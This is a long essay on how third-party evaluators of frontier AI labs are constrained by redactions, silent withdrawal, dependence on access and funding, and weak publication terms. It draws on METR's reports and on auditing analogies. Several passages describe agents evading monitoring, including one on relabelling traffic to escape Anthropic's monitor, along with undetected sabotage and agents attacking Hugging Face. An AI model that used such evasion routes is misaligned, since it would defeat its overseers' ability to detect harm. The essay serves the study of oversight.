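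Epoch's results only weakly support METR's finding. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, so most of the speedup Epoch attributes to them falls inside METR's baseline period. Someone could accept all of Epoch's results and still doubt that Anthropic sped up again in October 2025.

Readers can test the second claim by redoing the calculation, but the result depends heavily on where the faster period starts. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index, gives speedup ratios for Anthropic's models up to Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio is 2.0 if the faster period starts at Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.86 if it starts at Claude Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 if it starts at Claude Opus 4.6. The last ratio compares a rise of 15.7 points a year before that start with 67.4 after it, and it depends on very few models. Mythos's score is also uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure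 it well.

How fast a model seems to have advanced also depends on which models it is compared with. A post by Benjamin Todd points out two apparently contradictory results. Mythos seemed to be on trend on the general index, but on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in only 2.2 months. A commenter replied that both charts used the same scores from Anthropic, and that one converted them to allow comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the same model can look on trend for the industry even when it is well ahead of the trend set by Anthropic's earlier models. METR's two estimates, 1.4 and 1.9, differ in much the same way.

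Outsiders can also partly judge the productivity claim. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold figure was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR thought even those answers might be too high. Anthropic staff have better models than those workers had, but if they were thinking of speed when they gave the 12-fold figure, the value of their work probably rose by much less.

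The claim about the cause is much harder to test. According to Rodriguez, METR considered other explanations, such as a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. An outsider could object that several smaller breakthroughs in a row could keep progress fast for a year. METR may have ruled this out with its data on who contributed what at Anthropic, but readers can't tell whether it did.

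### Grounds for trusting METR's judgment

For the last two claims in the table, readers mostly have to judge whether METR tends to get such things right. Its record on Anthropic is encouraging. In May, METR (2026) publicly rejected part of the company's argument about automated research, objecting, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job. By November, METR had found roughly that kind of speedup, with AI mainly assisting human researchers. METR raised the possibility before it had the detailed data, which is better evidence of good judgment than a confident explanation afterwards.

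A good record on one question doesn't automatically carry over to another, though. METR has a lot of experience testing models and reviewing companies' arguments, but working out why a company of this size has sped up is closer to economics, and METR has few earlier attempts at it that readers could score. The earlier projects in which METR vouched for redactions are also limited evidence. When Sato wrote in 2025 that the redactions to the GPT-5 report had not affected METR's conclusions, readers couldn't check that either.

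METR also changed its mind during the project. Its staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder as it goes on and much of AI's progress has come from adding computing power. An evaluator is harder to dismiss when it reaches a conclusion it didn't expect than when it sets out to confirm its fears. Zvi was less impressed, because he thought METR should have expected the result. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5.

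METR's disclosure of disagreement within its team is another reason for some trust. It attributed its main conclusion to "most" of the staff who worked on the project and wrote that substantial uncertainty and disagreement remained. Readers therefore know that people who had seen the hidden evidence could still reject the conclusion. Knowing what the dissenters believed would have been more useful. Someone who put the speedup at 1.7 would barely disagree, but someone who thought there had been almost none would be raising an important objection. Publishing each person's estimate would reveal nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, as long as Anthropic hadn't redacted the numbers themselves.

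Agreement within the team is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone had the same data and the same two guides at Anthropic. If those two had missed something, the whole team would probably have missed it too.

A second evaluator could help more, especially one that started out sceptical, and Redwood Research is an obvious candidate. In April 2026, its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and asked the company to publish the question's wording and how long people had spent answering. It also asked Anthropic to explain its own view of the speedup, even if the company had to redact some of the reasons. According to Zvi, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

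If Greenblatt read the 100-page report and the underlying data and reached an estimate close to METR's, many doubters would probably accept METR's estimate. If he still thought the figure was 1.3, readers would learn that METR's conclusion depended heavily on how it had interpreted the evidence. Ideally, he would choose which data to ask for and write down his own estimate before reading METR's. Anthropic could keep every redaction in place. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would have two separate judgments from people who had expected different results.

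Readers will also be able to check some of the claims later. When Anthropic releases the models that METR knew only by codenames, anyone can run public benchmarks on them and see whether the scores fit METR's trend. Readers can also roughly test the claim about bottlenecks over the 12 months from October 2026. If progress keeps getting faster, METR will look right. If it slows, Anthropic's own delays will make the result hard to interpret, because outsiders won't easily be able to tell whether the company hit a limit or chose to wait.

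## Quiet withdrawal and the evaluator's need for continued access

A company can influence a public report before it redacts anything. It can withdraw from the assessment without the public knowing, or the evaluator can hold back because it wants to be invited back. A redaction statement doesn't help readers detect either problem.

### How a company could leave the 2026 pilot

METR let each of the four companies in its pilot withdraw silently. According to METR's summary of the report, a company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for publication.

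METR wrote each company's private report before asking which facts it could publish, so a company could read what METR had found about its models before deciding whether to withdraw. It had to decide before seeing the public report, which METR wrote only after the companies had approved their facts. If the right to withdraw had expired before the private report arrived, a company would have had to decide based on what it already knew about itself, which might have been much less than METR found.

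METR does not say in its summary whether any company used the option to withdraw. It could hardly have done so without weakening its promise. If METR announced that no company had withdrawn whenever that was true, readers would infer from a later report without the announcement that one had.

xAI is a good example of what readers can't find out. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, xAI has given METR access and tokens (credit for using its models), but it was not one of the four participants. METR may never have invited xAI, xAI may have declined, or it may have joined and left. There is no public reason to favour the last explanation, but no way to rule it out either.

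### Why silence can give bad news away

An argument from economics implies that silent exit should be useless. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made it in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know more than their buyers.

Suppose ten companies each have a different safety grade from 1 to 10. Each can publish proof of its grade at no cost, and none can fake it. The company with a 10 publishes. Readers now know that the silent companies have grades from 1 to 9, so they expect a silent company to be about a 5. The company with a 9 doesn't want to be taken for a 5, so it publishes too. That lowers the silent companies' average to 4.5, which gives the company with an 8 a reason to publish, and so on down the scale. In the end only the company with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, and readers correctly assume that silence means the worst grade.

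The argument depends on readers knowing that every company has a grade. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has private information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

The result changes if there are also ten companies that nobody has graded and that readers expect to be average, at 5.5. If the companies with grades 1 to 4 stay silent, readers see 14 silent companies. Their expected grades add up to 65 (55 for the ungraded companies and 10 for the others), an average of about 4.6. The company with a 5 therefore does better by publishing, while those with grades 1 to 4 do better by staying silent, and the company with a 1 gains the most. The process that exposed everyone in the first example stops halfway because readers can't tell the low-graded companies from the ungraded ones.

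A company that can withdraw from a report without public notice can hide bad findings. When a developer is missing, readers don't know whether the evaluator ever assessed it, so they can't conclude from its absence that it did badly.

### An invented industry of 200 companies

A hypothetical example shows how much a silent exit can hide. Suppose 30% of the companies in an industry of 200 have serious safety problems. An evaluator invites 100 companies without regard to their problems, and all of them accept. Of those 100, 30 have serious problems.

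Each company reads its private report and decides whether to stay. Half of the companies with serious problems (15) leave, as do 10% of the others (7).

| Group | Serious problems | No serious problems | Total | Chance of serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed and published | 15 | 63 | 78 | 19% |
| Joined and left | 15 | 7 | 22 | 68% |
| Never invited | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Absent for either reason | 45 | 77 | 122 | 37% |

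A reader who sees a company in the published report should put the chance that it has serious problems at 15 out of 78, or 19%. If exits are visible, the chance for a company that left is 15 out of 22, or 68%. If exits are silent, the reader can't tell the 22 companies that left from the 100 that were never invited. Of these 122 absent companies, 45 have serious problems, so the reader should put the chance for each at 37%.

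Leaving silently therefore lowers a troubled company's apparent risk from 68% to 37%, not far above the 30% that readers would have assumed before the project began. It also gives readers reason to think somewhat worse of the uninvited companies, even though those companies did nothing.

Silence protects a company less when the evaluator invited more companies. If the evaluator had invited all 200 and everyone knew it, any absence would show that the company had withdrawn, and the figure would be 68% again. If it had invited only 20, the figure for an absent company would be about 31%. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a reader might guess that METR invited all the obvious ones. The absence of a leading developer would then be more suspicious than the 37% suggests. But in such a small group, a busy legal department or an approaching share sale could easily explain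 one company's absence.

The result also depends on troubled companies leaving more often than the rest. If 10% of each group left, a company with published findings would have a 30% chance of serious problems, the same as the industry-wide rate, and readers could infer nothing from an exit.

Exits distort the picture of the industry even if the evaluator describes every remaining company accurately. A random sample of four from the 200 companies has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of including none with serious problems. For a sample of four from the 78 that published, the chance is about 43%. METR wanted its pilot to help it judge the industry as a whole, so this is a weakness of the design whether or not any company left in 2026.

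### Why an evaluator might offer an exit anyway

Fewer companies may join if they can't withdraw. A company can't know when it signs up what the evaluator will find, and METR's pilot had no established template that could have reassured companies' lawyers.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented industry no longer lets companies withdraw. Half of the 70 sound companies now refuse the invitation, and so do 24 of the 30 with serious problems. The public gets reports on 41 companies instead of 78, and only 6 of those 41 have serious problems, compared with 15 before. The other 59 companies never receive a private report. When companies could withdraw, all 100 received one, including the 15 troubled companies that left, and some of those 15 might have fixed what the evaluator found.

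These refusal rates are also invented. If only 10% of each group refused, the evaluator would publish 90 reports, 27 of them on troubled companies, and the public would be better off without the exit. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Four companies took part on METR's terms in early 2026, but that is little evidence of whether they would have accepted stricter ones.

Even if withdrawal were banned, a company that expects a bad result could decline the evaluation at the start, and the public would not learn of the refusal unless the evaluator published its invitations.

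Companies had less to gain from withdrawing in the pilot than in the example, because METR left many facts unattributed and didn't rank the participants. A company with an embarrassing private report could stay without readers knowing which of the four companies an unattributed finding described. An evaluator that names companies gives them more reason to leave, so its tougher report may cover a better-behaved group.

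By autumn, some companies had made it harder for themselves to withdraw quietly. OpenAI named the four assessors it had signed agreements with, and thezvi quotes Apollo's promise to publish two reports on its work with OpenAI, so people would probably notice if neither appeared.

### What METR has said about its relationships

METR has been unusually frank about its need for continued access. It wrote in its summary that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. This affected the design of the pilot, including the decision to offer silent exit, as well as smaller judgments. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions.

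Each of these choices is easy to defend, because a careful evaluator should drop a weak claim that doesn't matter much. But METR mentioned only unflattering claims here, and a report can become too favourable if flattering claims don't have to meet the same standard. Suppose an evaluator has ten minor observations about a company, all equally shaky, five favourable and five unfavourable. If it cuts only the unfavourable ones to avoid an argument, each cut is reasonable, but the report makes the company look better than the evidence does.

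Contesting a redaction involves a similar imbalance, because the evaluator annoys company staff whose help it will soon need, while the benefit goes to outside readers. In the pilot, METR itself also decided which redactions were relevant enough to mention, so readers can't tell how often it gave in to the company.

A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring of 2026. It is less clear after that summer's incidents, when OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face and companies began publicly promising independent evaluation. A developer that broke with METR in November would have had to justify the decision.

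An evaluator can feel this pressure without being greedy or timid. It may sincerely think that a harsh sentence now would lose it the access it needs to catch something worse next year, and in any single case it could be right. But it can use the same reasoning every time, and the reasoning is most tempting when the findings are serious, because those are the most likely to end its relationship with the company.

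A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's post about third-party assessment compared the assessor's position to having a sibling who tells you everything. If the sibling does something seriously wrong, you can either tell your parents and ruin the relationship or keep quiet and become complicit. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning".

There is some evidence that METR can resist the pressure created by its need for continued access. In its May review, METR said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. NDTV reports that five months later Anthropic gave METR's staff access close to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Such evidence is inevitably one-sided because readers never see the criticisms an evaluator dropped.

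### Waiting for the next invitation

If every company cut METR off, it could still do some work, such as testing public models. But 12 of the 15 evaluation reports it lists came from partnerships with developers, including every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The three done without company involvement all cover Chinese models. Without the companies, METR would lose access to the unreleased models, internal data and interviews behind its most important reports of 2026.

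Redwood Research depends less on access. Shlegeris, who works there, wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". That makes Redwood's criticism of a developer a little easier to trust. It may also mean that Redwood sees less of what happens inside these companies, since evaluators with closer relationships usually get more internal evidence.

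Newer evaluators are in a weaker position. NDTV reports that Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the two higher levels, they can publish without approval, subject to redactions, and at the top level they also get access similar to an employee's. METR started at the top level, while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the lowest, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review.

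This might be a sensible way to build trust, since a company can reasonably want to see how a new evaluator handles secrets before sharing more. But SecureBio is then judging Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to promote SecureBio. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by saying in advance that the decision depends only on competence and security, though SecureBio would still have to believe it.

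OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 also leave much undecided. Transluce, a research organisation, is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests in an initial engagement of six weeks. Thezvi reports that both sides intend a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. Both evaluators will therefore be writing about OpenAI while they wait for it to finalise further work they want to do.

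Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week working at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He thought the negotiations should have been unnecessary, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised access like an employee's.

Evaluators also depend on individual employees being willing to talk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, criticised the new agreements because they thought the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly fired for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He didn't take a position on whether the firings were justified, but thought they could discourage others. Employees who aren't sure what is safe to say will probably say less, and the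 evaluator may never learn what they left out.

Some proposed security measures could make evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that companies and evaluators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Companies have reason to want this, since an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. A large organisation could still send different people to each company if the rule applied only to individual staff, but if it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on one developer for all its embedded work.

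Evaluators also worry about retaliation. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for auditors against possible sanctions by technology companies. A company can also punish an evaluator without a formal sanction by inviting someone else for the next evaluation.

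*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) addresses this risk by proposing standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also proposes a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditing jobs, in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to soften criticism of it, even if their current employer has no conflict of interest.

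### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, and some decline. It said in November 2025 that it makes the offer because it wants the field to have stable funding, and that no payment depends on the results of an assessment.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments and relies on donations, so it has no fee to lose by publishing an unfavourable report on OpenAI. This is a real advantage, but METR does accept free access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR doesn't count these as compensation, but OpenAI counts credits for using its models as a form of compensation, so under OpenAI's definition METR is partly paid.

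OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but it doesn't cover future contracts. A commercial evaluator that receives its full fee for a harsh report still loses money if the company stops hiring it because of that report.

Refusing payment has drawbacks too. Only organisations with generous donors can afford it, which limits the number of evaluators and tends to favour those that donors already know. Donations could also push an evaluator in the opposite direction from fees, because someone who gives money to METR out of fear of AI might be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one.

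An evaluator funded by donations still needs access. On its fundraising page, METR lists the four-company risk report among the work donors have supported. METR could not have written that report without the companies' cooperation. If the companies stopped cooperating, METR might find it harder to show donors what their money had achieved.

According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. It isn't clear how this applies to Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic has also engaged, since commercial firms usually charge for their work. Perhaps "funding" means investment or grants, not ordinary fees.

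A company could also influence an evaluator by offering to buy it. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. He thought Goodfire's work looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though an evaluator's owners might behave differently if they hoped for a better offer.

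Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Three of the authors worked at METR, though the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with everything in it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this kind of dependence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

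Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year field experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in their sample to new rules and left the others to hire auditors as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting the plants choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

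Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

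Honest reports gave the regulator better information and also led the plants to cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the reduction.

For AI, the most worrying result is how far the auditors' reports were from the truth when the plants chose and paid them. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their evaluators. METR doesn't charge for its assessments, but the experiment doesn't show how much difference that makes, because the researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and how their results were checked all at the same time. METR is fairly safe if the auditors in Gujarat misreported mainly because the plants paid them, but it has much the same problem as they did if the main cause was the plants' power to choose.

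The comparison also fails because AI risk is harder to measure than pollution. An engineer can return to a chimney a few weeks later, take another reading and compare it with a legal limit. No instrument can similarly test the claim that an AI agent could plausibly escape its developer's control, and two honest evaluators might disagree about it. Rewarding evaluators for accuracy would be very hard without a way to establish the correct answer.

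Gujarat also had hundreds of plants. The law required them to submit to an audit, so a regulator could assign auditors at random. In 2026, a developer that disliked its randomly chosen evaluator could have declined to take part.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The commenter who described the talkative sibling also mentioned Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid losses and debts in partnerships outside the company's books. The month before the bankruptcy, Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million.

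Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron. It earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, roughly half for auditing and half for consulting and other services. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from his role overseeing the account.

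Enron's fees were a small part of Andersen's income, which was around $9 billion a year worldwide, and the firm could have survived without them. But the Houston partners who handled the account had much more at stake than the firm as a whole. Well-funded evaluators could have a similar problem. With $71 million in new commitments, METR doesn't need any one company's fee, but a researcher who has spent months building trust with one developer's staff may still be reluctant to lose that trust.

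Mother Jones reported that OpenAI has the power to approve individual members of many assessment teams, which is another partial parallel to the removal of Bass. A company with that power can keep a critic off the team from the start, so it doesn't need to ask the evaluator to remove one.

The two cases are otherwise very different. Andersen sold Enron consulting as well as audits, and METR sells developers neither. Enron's managers also deceived Andersen about some of the partnerships, so dependence explains only part of the failure. Once other accountants had the documents, they could check Andersen's work against written rules and see that it was wrong. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding when a risk is "plausible", so it would be much harder to show that one had softened a judgment to keep its access.

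## Terms that would limit what a company can withhold

In METR's May and November reports, and in the Hugging Face investigation, the company could remove any non-public fact about itself for any reason. Researchers, evaluators and some of the companies have since proposed ways to narrow that right, or to limit its effect by showing the evidence to someone else. The proposals address different weaknesses, and most need the consent of the companies they would restrain.

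### Redaction for listed reasons only

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a list of acceptable reasons for redacting information in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

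*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that, although Anthropic's reports about itself run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An unlimited right to redact gives a company some of the same control over an evaluator's report.

If the agreement lists the permitted reasons for withholding information, a company has to claim one of them to remove a fact, and an evaluator that thinks the claim is false can accuse the company of breaking the agreement. Without a list, the company can remove a fact because it is embarrassing and never has to say so.

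Two of Amodei's four reasons are fairly narrow. Legal privilege protects confidential advice from lawyers, and third parties' confidences might include a customer's data or a supplier's prices. These would rarely hide how a model behaves, although a company could try to make an awkward incident review privileged by having its lawyers commission it.

Security and commercial sensitivity are much broader grounds for withholding. In the earlier invented example, a company could honestly call the monitoring system's missed attacks, gap in coverage and slow reviews security-sensitive, because each fact would help an attacker. The list would then allow the same deletions as an unlimited right, and readers would again have only the conclusion.

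An agreement could let a company withhold a vulnerability until it has fixed it or until 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. Security researchers often treat software flaws this way. A gap in monitoring coverage is much less useful to an attacker once the company has closed it, and companies can sometimes do that quickly. In METR's first test of Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some agents' calls to other agents unmonitored. With a time limit, the public would eventually see serious findings. However, some flaws take longer than 90 days to fix, and an old flaw can point attackers towards a new one.

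### Would the list have changed the November report?

The November report on Anthropic is a hard test for such terms because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The agreement behind the report did not list permitted reasons for redaction. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to METR's summary of the redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

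Amodei's list would probably have prevented few of the redactions, and possibly none. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish defended them partly as commercially sensitive, and commercial sensitivity is on the list. He also argued that the details would give rivals a roadmap for going faster. That reason is not clearly on the list, because it concerns the public's safety more than the company's security. In practice this would hardly matter, since information that helps a rival go faster is almost always commercially sensitive too.

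The ban on removing unfavourable findings would have been hard to enforce as well, since a fact can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. For example, evidence that a company's research is going more slowly than investors believe would look bad for the company and be useful to its competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR did its work, so almost any new number about the pace of its research could have affected the share price. Unless the agreement defines "commercially sensitive", a company can apply the term to any finding that might drive away customers.

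A tighter definition could count a fact as commercially sensitive only if a competitor could use it to build, improve or price its own product. Damage to the company's reputation would not count. Under this definition, Anthropic could still have withheld its training methods and much of the analysis of bottlenecks. It would have had a weaker case for withholding more detailed estimates of the speedup, unless those estimates also revealed which methods had worked.

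Someone would still have to settle disputes. If the company decides, the list is little more than a promise to be reasonable. If the evaluator decides, it could publish a valuable secret by mistake, and the company might guard against that by sharing less from the start. A neutral reader could rule on disputed passages, but that would add some delay and let one more person know the secrets.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a less demanding option: publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. Readers would learn that the evaluator thought a redaction was unjustified, though not what it hid. This would give companies some reason to make fewer redactions that evaluators dispute.

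Anthropic has already used a format that would support this in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it footnoted each of five redactions with a reason. Doing the same for a 100-page document with much of its evidence removed would be tedious, but Anthropic could at least have published how many passages it removed for each reason. Readers would then have known whether the roadmap argument accounted for most of the missing evidence or only a little.

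### The promise of embedded evaluators

Amodei's essay mainly called for slowing AI development, and outside access was the first of the three steps he proposed. He committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, which *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes as permanent. The team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's internal risk-assessment staff.

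According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted such a team to check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same approach. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled only general support.

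Embedded access can help evaluators find problems they would otherwise miss, which no publication term can do. During its test at Anthropic, METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could avoid the monitoring entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR said some of the vulnerabilities would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator working from a questionnaire would probably not have asked about that setting.

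Deeper access also makes the publication terms matter more, because the evaluator learns more that it may not be allowed to publish, as METR did in its November assessment.

By November, both companies had taken steps to keep their promises. Anthropic had given METR nearly the same access as an employee and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions. OpenAI had signed its agreements with four assessors, though for more limited projects.

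"Subject to redactions" could mean that Anthropic may redact only for Amodei's four reasons, or for any reason. The November report does not show which applies to the embedded team, because it came from a separate project. The embedded team's reports will be better evidence, particularly if they list the reasons Anthropic was allowed to use.

### How much to publish, and how often

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. The invented monitoring system shows how much they differ.

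| Level of disclosure | What the public might learn |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place |
| A statement that the review occurred | An evaluator reviewed this company's monitoring in March |
| A summary report | The monitoring has serious gaps, the evaluator could not test one system, and the company has accepted three of five recommendations |
| A detailed report | The monitoring missed 9 of 40 planted attacks, how the evaluator planted them, and why it thinks undetected sabotage is plausible |

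Publishing only the fact that a review took place can do harm, because some readers will assume from a company's participation that its practices are sound. A summary is more useful, but the evaluator and the company can disagree about what belongs in it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that someone wants to leave out because nobody was hurt, even though it revealed an important weakness.

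They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would have editorial control and would say whether any redactions affect its conclusions. The company would have a limited time to point out factual errors. It would then publish its own response, stating which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects any others.

The company's response would be useful even when much of the evidence stays secret. Readers who can't judge a finding for themselves can still see whether the company accepted it and promised to fix the problem, and a later report can check whether the company fixed it.

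A quarterly schedule would be demanding. METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took 11 weeks, so a team working at that pace would have two weeks left each quarter to negotiate redactions and finish the report. Evaluators would need larger teams or narrower questions. But the schedule would match the default in SB 53, a California law under which developers report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, so the company's account and the evaluator's could cover the same period.

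The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings, as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. Unlike with a silent exit, readers would know that a review had taken place and that its findings were unpublished. In the invented industry of 200 companies, readers would put the chance of serious problems at 68% after a visible exit, compared with 37% after a silent one. Some companies with bad results would still rather be suspected of problems than have them proven, but a visible exit would hurt them more than a silent one.

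Charnock and colleagues leave a clause letting the company block publication out of their recommended terms, and elsewhere in the paper they call for guarantees that developers can't do this. Omitting the clause seems right for a company that already hosts evaluators continuously, because the company could otherwise allow three favorable quarterly reports and block the fourth. For a company that has never let an evaluator in, the clause might be worth accepting once.

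### Minimum conditions set by evaluators

Evaluators have also tried to agree on terms among themselves. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency that METR staff contributed to. In 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions to argue that evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

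These three conditions protect the evaluator's judgment by preventing a company from rewriting the conclusions or rewarding a favorable verdict, but they don't prevent it from withholding evidence. METR reached its own conclusions in November and takes no payment for its assessments, so its report could have met all three conditions with most of the key evidence still missing.

A shared standard gives evaluators more bargaining power. An evaluator that refuses bad terms on its own may lose the work to a less strict one, as a university department might lose a drug trial. If every established evaluator refuses the same terms, a company has to accept better ones or explain why it hired someone unknown. The standard would be hardest on new evaluators, because they need work to build a reputation and are least able to turn it down.

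METR has published principles for working with AI companies on projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. For example, in its November report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the report's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

This right is a useful minimum because it lets METR warn readers about missing evidence even if the company would rather it didn't. METR gave such a warning in November. But the right doesn't limit what a company can remove, and METR doesn't always have it. METR and Redwood lacked it for their test of OpenAI's monitoring, which they published two weeks before the November report.

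METR has also proposed three subjects that developers should let it examine. As METR describes them, it would analyse:

- a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment
- whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without being caught
- how much automation is accelerating the growth of its models' capabilities

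Settling the subjects in advance would make it harder for a company to exclude the worst problem. In the Hugging Face investigation, the seven questions agreed on 29 July (MINT Research, *Agent Risks and Oversight*, 2026) left out how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. If METR put the same questions to every developer, readers would at least notice when a question went unanswered. However, a fixed set of questions may miss next year's most serious risk.

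### Taking a finding to the board or the government

Better publication terms don't help much if an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw that should stay secret and the company doesn't fix it. METR's public account of its first test at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for that situation, so METR apparently had no agreed next step if Anthropic had refused to act. Anthropic did act quickly on some serious findings.

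Charnock and colleagues propose that an evaluator first report concerns to a senior employee formally responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

An employee may have reasons to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to act on it. A board has more authority, but may not be independent enough to use it. Either way, the evaluator also has to find out what happened next, which is hard if it was on site for only three weeks. This difficulty is one of the better arguments for a permanent team.

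As these arrangements mature, the authors would let evaluators turn to a government body as a last resort and give it a tailored, largely unredacted report. The agreement would define in advance which concerns qualify, who receives them and what the evaluator must still keep secret. The authors accept that this could make companies less willing to take part voluntarily. They also want agreements to preserve individual evaluators' whistleblowing rights and protect those evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own employer.

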